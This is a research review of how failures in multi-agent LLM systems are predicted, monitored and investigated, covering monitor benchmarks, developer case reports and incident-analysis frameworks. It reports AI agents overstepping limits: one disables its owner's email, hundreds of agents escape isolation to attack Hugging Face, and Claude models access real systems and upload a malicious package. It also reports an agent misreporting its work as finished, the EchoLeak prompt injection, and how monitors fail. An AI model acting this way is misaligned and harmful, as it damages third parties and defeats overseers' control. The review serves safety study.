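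This test also cannot measure how many sound runs ProMAS would stop, because every run in Who&When failed. It is unclear where the counts for successful runs came from, but they may be counts of steps that preceded the error in failed runs.

### Learned events and a finite-state model

PrefixGuard estimates whether a run will fail but does not locate errors. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained it on over 62,000 traces from four general agent benchmarks, labelled only by final outcome. These benchmarks do not test coordination, so the results are only indirect evidence about teams of agents.

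For each benchmark, a language model first proposes how to extract the action, tool, result and status from a step. An ordinary program then does the extraction, so monitoring needs no further language model calls. A small network assigns each step to one of 16 or 32 event types that it learns during training. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary after every event, then estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, or at any later point. The warning threshold is set using whole successful runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

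In all 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon, PrefixGuard had higher average precision across thresholds than four older methods for monitoring logs and business processes. The table gives its results for predicting failure at any later point. The lead is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failures caught | Sound runs stopped | Lead |
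|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | Mixed tasks | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 88% | 11% | 62% |

A shorter horizon gives later warnings and sometimes catches more failures. On τ²-Bench, a monitor trained to predict failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failures, but its lead fell to 17%.

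These are the best figures in this field for warning before a run ends, but part of the performance may come from recognising hard tasks. Every task in the test set also appeared in training, in other runs. If almost every agent fails a task, a monitor that recognises it can predict failure without any sign that the current run is going badly. It could also recognise weak models, since the traces come from 39 models. A baseline that predicted from the task or the model alone would show how much such recognition contributes, but none of the main baselines does this.

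The learned events make an alarm easier to inspect, but they are not needed to raise it. A recurrent network that received the step records directly scored 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher. Huang and colleagues use the events to build a finite-state model, in which each event moves the run from one state to another and each state has its own estimated risk. The models had between 5 and 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the recurrent network's performance. In one phone-support case, the model showed a failed run returning to a high-risk state as the agent repeated its repairs without ever switching the phone off the 2G network.

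### Loops, stalls and tool errors

A much simpler approach is to count signs of trouble. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a team of an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent on the 165 GAIA validation tasks. Their program warns when the orchestrator repeats an action or alternates between two, when several searches in a row return no new sources or facts, or when tools fail repeatedly. It also warns about missing evidence and a shrinking budget.

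Of the 165 runs, 67 ended without a usable answer, and 56 of those had received a warning. On average, 58.1% of the tokens in these 56 runs came after the first warning. Stopping the runs at that warning could have saved at most this share of their tokens, before subtracting any loss from stopping good runs.

Automatically stopping every run with a warning would have lost many usable answers. The paper's counts for each difficulty level add up to 83 runs with a warning, so 27 of them still produced a usable answer. Recall was therefore 84% and precision 67%, with warnings in 28% of the usable runs. In one usable run with a warning, the execution agent failed three times in a row, but the team found good evidence by other means and finished. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend changing strategy or looking closer after a warning instead of stopping automatically.

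"Usable" means only that the orchestrator marked its final response as usable. An LLM grader checked 30 of these answers against the reference answers and found 12 correct. Some of the 27 apparent false alarms may therefore have been justified, and many wrong answers probably came without a warning. Some of the program's recall is also true almost by definition, because a loop can both trigger a warning and cause a run to end without an answer.

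A pilot used the warnings to make the team vary its searches or gather more evidence. The team produced usable answers on 8 of 10 medium-difficulty tasks, compared with 53 of 86 in the original runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of tokens used after a warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% figure comes from a single failed run.

### What the warnings rest on

| Method | Tested on multi-agent runs | What the alarm responds to | Sound runs stopped |
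|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | Yes, mostly teams of two | An error in the visible messages | 2% |
| ProMAS | Yes, Who&When | Changes of meaning that resemble past failures | Not measured |
| PrefixGuard | No | Sequences of steps that often preceded failure | 7–13% |
| Trace signals | Yes, one team of three | Loops, stalls, tool errors, budget | 28% |

None of the four takes the topology as an input, and none of the studies varies it while keeping the tasks and models fixed. The warnings are based on what the agents do during a run, so their success is not evidence that the architecture predicts failure. The topology could still affect how easy the signs are to see. For example, when an orchestrator repeats a search, the repetition appears in one place, while in a decentralized team the same loop may be spread over several agents' messages.

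Abnormal behaviour is also easier to detect than wrong content. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents lightweight monitors that learn the pattern of healthy runs and raise an alarm when a run departs from it. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of planted loops but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. On a separate safety benchmark, it flagged 51% of runs in which an agent exceeded its authority and 4% of those with inaccurate information.

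The software team's missing rule is a failure of content. The agents do not loop, no tool fails and every test passes, so a monitor that counts signs of trouble would not raise a warning.

### Moving a monitor to another system

Dubey reports the clearest negative result. A monitor calibrated on runs by one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was then tested on runs by Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kind of tasks and the same tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model's healthy runs raised its AUROC to 0.885, which suggests that the old calibration caused the poor result. A company that replaces the model behind its agents may need to recalibrate its monitor before it can trust the alarms.

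The same kind of monitor did poorly in another way on AFTraj-2K. With a threshold meant to stop 5% of sound runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures, no better than raising alarms at random, despite a respectable AUROC of 0.745. These monitors need time to accumulate evidence, and 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error, which leaves little time to act even if the alarm is immediate.

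AgentForesight's apparently better transfer to Who&When is based on two percentages that cannot refer to the same traces. Zhang and colleagues report that its auditor named the right step in 57.7% of traces, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. The auditor's scores fit 15 correct answers out of 26, or a multiple of that, while GPT-4.1's fit 8 out of 21 or a multiple. Neither fits the full benchmark of 184 traces. If the paper scored each model only on runs where it raised an alarm, an auditor that raised none on difficult runs would have an advantage. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so the auditor's false-alarm rate on unfamiliar systems remains unknown.

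ProMAS was trained and tested on the same benchmark. Huang and colleagues say that PrefixGuard's performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured. The trace signals come from one team with one configuration.

### Whether an agent's confidence predicts failure

A developer could also ask the agents how likely they are to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task, without knowing its grade. That is too late to stop the run, but a developer could still use the rating to keep a doubtful result from reaching the user.

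Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Their discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved on customer-service tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models.

The study used one standard agent loop for each benchmark and did not cover teams, where it is also unclear whose confidence to use. In the software team, the coder could be rightly confident that the program matches the specification, and the tester that it passes the tests, but neither rating would indicate that the specification is incomplete.

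An agent's uncertainty about individual words does not seem to help the monitors much either. Their AUROC did not change when Dubey removed this information in four sets of runs.

### From an alarm to a repair

A correct warning helps only if an agent or person acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces how faults entered 95 failed multi-agent runs, and reports that they entered early, often before the step that human annotators had called decisive. In most runs the trace already held the evidence needed to stop, although hindsight makes it easier to recognise. The fault was detected in about a third of the runs, but no response ever removed it.

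More precise checks can make it easier to respond to a warning. For tasks that end in a calculated total, Dubey wrote one program that recomputes the total from the tool results and another that checks that the agent made every required call. On 120 new runs, the two together caught 93% of failures and raised no alarm in 64 correct runs. They run at the end, before the user receives the answer, so they trade early warning for precision. They also work only for tasks whose correct steps a developer can specify in advance.

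Dubey then resumed 55 failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Resuming with no further information recovered 16% of the runs, and telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%. Supplying the values the check had found, often including the correct total, recovered 36%.

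## Reports from live multi-agent systems

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the tasks and often planted the faults. Developers who run agent teams on their own projects encounter unplanned failures, and a few have published what went wrong and what they changed. In the cases below, agents depended on each other's messages or on shared files. Accidents that one agent causes on its own are excluded because they are not coordination failures, even if other agents are running in the same system.

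### Vague instructions from a lead agent

Anthropic's Research feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's documents. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the work, starts subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Much of that gain may come from extra computation, since such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many.

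In early versions, agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted each other with updates. The lead agent also gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic attributes the duplicated work to the vague instructions. Its developers rewrote the lead agent's prompt so that each subagent receives an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. They also added rules for matching effort to difficulty, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact. The company considers these changes effective but gives no before-and-after counts.

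Cemri and colleagues' MAST taxonomy, from the same year, covers part of this, but it has no specific label for two agents doing the same work at once. The closest label is for repeating steps.

Anthropic also warned that multi-agent systems were at the time a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, such as most coding. Within a year, several developers had tried large teams of coding agents.

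### Cursor's equal agents

Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes an attempt by Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, to build a web browser with hundreds of agents. The first design gave all agents equal status and one shared file that recorded who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task.

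The agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the overhead, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts of the browser, which Lin blames on the lack of hierarchy.

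A follow-up by Lin, *Towards self-driving codebases*, goes through the designs that came next.

| Design | What went wrong | What Lin changed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared file | Agents waited for locks and avoided hard tasks | Gave agents separate roles |
| A planner, one executor, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan could not adapt | Let the executor plan as it went |
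| One executor that plans and supervises | It stopped starting workers, did their work itself and declared the job finished too early | Separated planning from the work |
| Planners that can create sub-planners, and workers that report back to them | Some agents edited the same files at once | Accepted this as a cost of speed |

Two attempts at quality control also slowed the team. Lin added an integrator, an agent that had to approve and merge all the work, and it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Lin also required the whole program to be correct before any agent could save a change to the shared code. A single typo could then block every agent, and many of them rushed to fix the same error. In Perrow's terms, the rule made the system tightly coupled. Lin removed the integrator and allowed a small, steady number of errors, which an agent could clean up before a release.

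Lin tried these designs one after another, so the explanations have more support than the logs alone would give them. But the prompts and the project's instructions also changed along the way, and Lin thinks prompts matter more than the models or the software connecting them. The diagnosis that the executor had too many jobs came only in retrospect.

Programmers knew about the trouble with locks long before language models existed. But neither MAST nor the Gradient Institute's list of six failure modes includes agents avoiding hard tasks.

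### Sixteen agents building a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler. The team had no orchestrator, and its agents did not message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared repository. Agents claimed tasks by adding files to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

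Carlini's design resembles the one that failed at Cursor, yet it worked for most of the project. One likely reason is that Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, while Cursor's all needed the same file. Carlini's agents also had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. But the two projects used different models, and neither developer tried both ways of locking on the same project.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which, unlike the tests, was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

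Carlini fixed this by using GCC, an established compiler, to split up the problem. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could move some of those files to GCC to narrow the search. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files, and the team eventually compiled the whole kernel.

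The agents stopped getting in each other's way once they had separate problems to solve, although the topology stayed the same, with a shared repository and no orchestrator. This is unusually good evidence for a case report, and it supports Carlini's explanation that the trouble came from a task the agents could not divide.

New features often broke parts of the compiler that had worked before, so Carlini later added automatic tests to keep such changes out of the shared code. This worked less well than the earlier fix, and new features and repairs still frequently broke old features at the end of the project. A single agent could make the same mistakes, so it is unclear how much of this was a coordination failure.

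Anthropic's 2025 warning was therefore about half right. The team of agents produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000, so coding in general was not beyond them. But they got stuck when their work stopped being independent, which also fits Kim and colleagues' view that teams do badly when steps depend on each other.

### Larger teams later in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator used 64 agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a fixed workflow for each file. One agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so that they would not inherit its assumptions.

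The first attempt at all 1,448 files went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared one working copy of the code, including each other's uncommitted changes. One agent ran a command that set these changes aside, another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner had the workflow's instructions forbid any Git command that did more than commit a specific file, and the work resumed. Sumner later sped it up by dividing the agents among four working copies, 16 to each.

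The explanation is convincing even without figures, because the fix addressed the commands that had caused the trouble. Earlier in the year, Lin had publicly reported a similar problem, in which many of Cursor's agents ran another Git command at the same time and interfered with each other.

Cursor then compared the old system with a redesigned one, in the closest thing to a controlled experiment among these cases (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Both systems had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and amount of time. The developers graded the results with a test suite that the agents did not know about. The table shows the runs with Grok 4.5.

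| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Conflicts between agents' changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests by the four-hour limit, while the old one passed 11% to 77%.

Lin identifies several failures behind the conflicts. Planners unaware of each other designed the same component twice, while others knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes. Some files grew so large that hundreds of agents were editing them. The new system has planners record decisions in shared documents, uses a separate agent to split oversized files, and adds several kinds of reviewer. All of this changed at once, apparently with one run per combination, so the comparison is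 good evidence for the redesign as a whole but not for any single fix.

Lin's later report also overturned one of the January conclusions. Lin had removed the integrator partly because workers could resolve conflicts themselves. The later report finds that they do this badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own, so the new system gives conflicts to a neutral agent. Both observations may have been right when they were made, since the old system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour and the new one at about 1,000 a second. But a developer who relied on the January explanation to design a faster system would have wrongly predicted that workers could still resolve their own conflicts.

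Failures also depended on the choice of model. Lin had planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but used GPT-5.5 instead because Sol fell into runaway spirals that the other models did not. A forecast based on the topology alone would have missed this difference between models.

### Six agents with chat and email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own computers, memory files, email and access to chat servers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents had no orchestrator and usually no common task. A few of the failures arose between agents, but most involved one agent and a person. In one case, an agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret.

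In the longest case, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a recurring job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

The researchers set up this exchange on purpose, and the instructions included no stopping point. It is evidence that such a loop can last, but not that agents often fall into one. Three earlier attempts to start a loop had not produced a lasting exchange. In one of them, Ash watched some files for changes, saw none for a few minutes and sensibly stopped.

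The idea came from an earlier incident that the agents' owner had mistaken for a failure between agents. Two agents kept replying to each other, and the owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had largely caused the exchange by prompting them every few messages to continue.

In another attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and publicly posted its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion in about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues attribute the mistake to how the chat system labelled Flux's messages, but they did not test this by changing the labels.

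Two agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected a fraudulent email that claimed someone had taken over their owner's accounts. Both then confirmed their decision by sending a question to one of those accounts. If the claim had been true, both would have been fooled, so their agreement added little assurance. Banu's formula for correlated errors describes this case, although the agents shared a source of evidence as well as a model. In a separate case, an agent passed another agent, without being asked, a set of rules that an outsider could edit.

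The agents also shared useful advice through the same chat channels that spread bad rules. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the first instructions failed on Mira's computer. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to be more careful.

Earlier work had already described this kind of loop. Shapira and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues on circular exchanges, and Reid and colleagues' 2025 list of hazards includes agents that talk in loops. Shapira and colleagues consider Flux's confusion about its own identity a new kind of failure, specific to agents that share a channel. They did not try a fix for either problem.

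### Shared state, an orchestrator and an independent check

The table compares the cases on three design features. Shared state means files that several agents can change or channels that several agents can post to.

| System | Shared state | Orchestrator | Independent check on results | Main coordination failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research feature | Little | Lead agent | Human testers and an LLM judge, during development | Duplicated searches |
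| Cursor, equal agents | Status file and code | None | None described | Waiting for locks, avoiding hard tasks |
| Cursor, planners and workers | Code | Several planners | A judge in some versions; hidden tests for SQLite | Duplicated designs, conflicting changes |
| Cursor, redesigned | Code and design documents | Several planners | Reviewers, and hidden tests afterwards | Far fewer conflicts |
| C compiler | Code and task claims | None | Test suites and GCC | All agents on the same bug |
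| Bun | Code | A fixed workflow | Two reviewers per writer, and a test suite | Agents undoing each other's work |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Chat channels | None | None built in | Exchange with no stopping point |

Knowing that agents share state helps a developer predict how a team will fail more than whether it will fail. When many agents edit the same files, a developer can reasonably expect them to overwrite each other's work or wait for each other. But the compiler team and Cursor's redesigned system both finished their projects while sharing code.

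Agents sometimes duplicated work even with an orchestrator, both under Anthropic's lead agent and under Cursor's planners. Systems without an orchestrator did not always fail. Agents of equal status made little progress at Cursor but built most of a compiler at Anthropic.

Independent checks caught faulty code more readily than they caught poor coordination. In one pair of SQLite runs, the old and new systems both eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the two systems worked equally well.

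### Which explanations someone tested

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vague instructions led to duplicated searches | Anthropic changed the prompt and reports improvement, without counts |
| Locks on one file slowed the team | Cursor removed the locks; overhead fell, but confusion remained |
| Equal status made agents avoid hard tasks | Cursor introduced roles, but also changed prompts |
| The kernel was a task that agents could not divide | Carlini divided it and left the team as it was |
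| Broad Git commands destroyed other agents' work | Sumner banned them, and the work resumed |
| Cursor's old design caused most of the conflicts | Old and new systems did the same task, but many things differed |
| Dividing the work helps mainly by keeping each agent's context small | Lin's own reading |
| Message labels confused Flux | Shapira and colleagues' own reading |

Explanations are strongest for narrow problems with narrow fixes. Explanations about an organisation's whole structure are harder to test, because developers rarely change only the structure. For example, after a single agent had run Anthropic's experimental shop at a loss, the company put a second agent above it as chief executive. The business stabilised, but The Decoder reports that the shop also received newer models and new locations, so the improvement is weak evidence that a manager helps.

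None of these developers reports the kind of controlled rerun that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, so some of the fixes could have worked for reasons other than the ones given.

### What case reports leave out

None of the reports gives a rate of coordination failure. Shapira and colleagues explicitly aimed to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Cursor's 70,000 conflicts come from one run, so they don't show how many similar teams would break down.

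Developers also choose what to publish. Cursor sells coding agents, Anthropic sells the models behind them, and Sumner works for Anthropic. Their reports mostly describe problems they later solved, since companies have less reason to write about projects they abandoned. Lin's SQLite report does mention the spirals that kept GPT-5.6 Sol out of the comparison.

The reports include few successful systems with the same features, because teams that used a shared file with locks and had no trouble probably did not write about it. Carlini's compiler is one success to compare with Cursor's failure with locks, but one success is not enough to estimate the risk of failure.

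The published cases are also unusual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such systems may never have the problems that appear when hundreds of agents run for a week. Ordinary misunderstandings may also go unreported because they aren't interesting enough.

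Outsiders can check some of these accounts, because Shapira and colleagues published their agents' chat logs and the compiler's public history shows which tasks its agents claimed. So far, outsiders have mainly examined the finished code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes a generally favourable review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, but the quality of the finished code does little to explain why 16 agents once spent their time fixing the same bug.

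## How incident analyses are assessed and compared

In an incident analysis, an investigator works out what happened in a harmful event in a real system, and why. Developers who publish one seldom invite anyone else to check it, and two investigators can read the same logs and identify different causes. To rely on an analysis, readers need to know what evidence the investigator had, what other explanations they considered, and whether a second investigator would reach the same conclusion.

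### What an investigator needs to know

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that borrows from aviation and other fields where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. It distinguishes three kinds of cause. System factors are design choices that stay the same from one use to the next, such as training data, standing instructions, or the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool, or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, and the term does not assume a human-like mind.

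The table applies the framework to the software team whose planner left out the rule about existing orders.

| Kind of cause | How it might look in the software team | Evidence that would help check it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The planner's standing instructions ask for short specifications | System prompts, documentation, logs of recent changes |
| Contextual factor | The user mentioned existing orders only in passing | User prompts, outside information, records of the tools |
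| Cognitive error | The planner noticed the rule but judged it unimportant | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

All three could be true at once, and each suggests a different repair. A developer could change the planner's instructions, ask users to list their requirements, or add a handoff check.

Because much of this evidence is private, Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should contain from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks. The report should identify the exact model version and the tools, and it can include logs with personal information removed. The developer should keep the complete logs, the connecting code and a record of changes. An investigator who wants to rerun the incident also needs the original model version and settings. The logs may already be deleted when an investigator asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic deleted most logs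 after 30 days and, under agreements with some customers, stored none.

Public evidence can be too limited to show why a system failed. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let a malicious email with hidden instructions make it reveal a user's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

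That difference affects which repair to choose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of an agent that takes a destructive action. A simple filter that blocks such actions until a user approves them should be enough if the agent was merely confused, but an agent deliberately working against its developer would find a way around the filter. An investigator who stops at the first plausible explanation may therefore recommend a repair that fails.

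### Several agents, perhaps with several owners

Ezell and colleagues ask for the logs of every model in a multi-model system, which would cover the software team, but their list of causes has no category for messages between agents. The incomplete specification counts as poor information for the coder and as a cognitive error for the planner. Neither label shows that one agent depended on the other for the missing rule, so an analyst who later counts the labels could not find the handoff failures.

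A large incident in July 2026 shows that investigators need more than each agent's own log. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent did much of the coordinating. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

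A single agent's transcript would show an assignment arriving but might not show who had started it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, therefore matched messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators also had to reconstruct when each action happened.

OpenAI ran all of these agents and could hand over their transcripts, but if a customer's agent and a supplier's agent cause harm together, each company holds only half of the conversation, and one might already have deleted its half. An investigator would need both logs, a way to match their entries, and a record of what each agent was authorised to agree to. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that no secure system exists for sharing sensitive incident data between organisations, and that uncertainty about liability discourages companies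 from documenting incidents fully.

### One incident or many

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) distinguishes the causal analysis of a single incident from the search for patterns across many. An investigator of one incident wants every detail that could help separate one explanation from another, while someone comparing incidents needs the same few facts about each.

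For single incidents, they find that the main gap is in the records. Developers have no common standard for what to monitor after release, and agents' memory systems may not let an investigator trace what happened, which is a particular problem when there are several agents. Reporting schemes also differ in how much detail they require at the start. Under the European Commission's template, reporters first give a likely cause and leave the root cause to a final report, while the OECD's scheme requires them to choose detailed categories of cause from the outset. Reporters may give useless answers to an open question with little guidance, but they may guess if they have to choose a category on the first day.

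Researchers comparing incidents lack common definitions and categories. Some databases include near misses, while others count only actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The case of the 1,200 agents on the message board could count as one incident lasting several days or as hundreds of separate ones.

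Broad categories can also hide the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking led to one and a misread stop sign led to the other, but a database without that context could list both as collisions with the same technical cause. For agent teams, the category "wrong output" would hide the difference between a coding agent that received a rule but didn't follow it and one that never received the rule.

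Sidhu and colleagues want to use incident collections for forecasting, as researchers already do in aviation and shipping, but they consider it an open problem which methods would carry over. Forecasting is also hard because incident databases leave out runs where nothing went wrong, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how much a feature such as a shared message channel raises the risk of failure.

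### The objection to the EU's draft guidelines

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The European Commission drafted guidelines and a template for these reports.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidelines assume a single system causes each incident through a single event. They point to pricing programs at German fuel stations, which reacted to each other until prices rose without any agreement between sellers, and to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems helped erase nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. No single program had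 to malfunction in either case. They want the guidelines to cover harm that arises from interactions or builds up over many events, and to give outsiders and whistleblowers a way to report it.

Neither of these examples involves language models, but the article also cites simulations in which interacting language models depleted a shared resource, such as a fishery, until the system collapsed. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to "an AI system" in the singular, and the Commission's template covers what went wrong with "the system". The definition also includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so it may apply to a system that was only one of several causes. But it does not specify which of several companies should report, or how an authority would discover that two reports describe the same event. The OECD's definition, by contrast, refers to "one or more AI systems" and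 to a "series of events".

To fix this, Sidhu and colleagues propose a form with a section that the reporter repeats for each system involved, a field for how the systems interacted, and an identifier that links later reports to the first. Creating the form could be fairly simple, but getting companies to fill in the section about someone else's agent would be harder.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote in January 2026 about draft guidelines, which they expected to become binding that August. Their objection therefore applies to the draft wording, which the Commission could still have changed.

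### Comparing methods and comparing analysts

Safety researchers have long compared accident analyses, most often those that use AcciMap, STAMP or HFACS. In AcciMap, the analyst places causes on levels from government down to physical events and links them with arrows. Leveson developed STAMP from the view that accidents result from inadequate control, so the analyst maps who was supposed to control what and looks for where that control failed. HFACS, which comes from aviation, gives the analyst fixed categories on four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves.

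Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to one accident, the 2008 drowning of six students and their teacher in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. The methods led to noticeably different sets of causes, partly because of their design. The highest of HFACS's four levels is the organisation, so an analyst who uses it as written has no category for a failure by a regulator. But its fixed categories make it easier to count causes across many accidents, whereas each AcciMap is a diagram of one accident. Underwood and Waterson (2014) made a similar comparison for the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England.

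Such comparisons show where each method directs an analyst's attention, but not whether two people using the same method would agree. The evidence on agreement is mixed at best. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) studied a version of HFACS that the Australian Defence Force used for air traffic control. Different people classified the same incidents, and some did so again later. Agreement was too low, both between people and over time, for the researchers to consider the system reliable.

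An agreement figure also depends on the formula used. Suppose two analysts of the software team's failure each list five causes and have three in common. Each has found 60% of the other's causes, but only 43% of the seven different causes appear on both lists. If the analysts had each picked five causes from a fixed list of ten, random picks would share 2.5 on average, so an overlap of three would be hardly better than guessing. The same overlap would be much more impressive if they had written their lists freely.

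Nobody seems to have compared how different analysts and methods explain the same incident in a live agent team. The nearest evidence is MP-Bench, whose experts often disagreed about which steps were faulty. A good study would give several analysts the same incident, assign each of them one of several methods, and keep them from seeing each other's work. Researchers could then separate disagreement between methods from disagreement between analysts.

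### When a second look changes the explanation

Anthropic has analysed one set of incidents twice and reached different conclusions. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Each run involved a single instance of Claude, and the investigators found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The incidents are still useful here because of how Anthropic investigated them.

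Anthropic's first account, in July 2026, covered three incidents found in a search of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

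The investigators applied different methods to the same transcripts of those three incidents. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The investigators showed the results of its actions, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In about 1% of its actions during the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real.

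They also reran the model from chosen points after editing what it saw. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%, which is strong evidence against the idea that the model was simply misled. But what the model believed was real still made some difference. When a line in the results stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

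A reminder about which systems were in scope showed how quickly the effect of an instruction can fade.

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The last row is the control that DoVer's repairs lacked, and it shows that rerunning the model did not by itself stop the misconduct. The tests still fall short of the executed counterfactuals that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. In reruns of several turns, another Claude model made up the results of each action, and the history still contained the tested model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more. Anthropic also used language models to grade the results, and trusts the differences between conditions more than the exact percentages.

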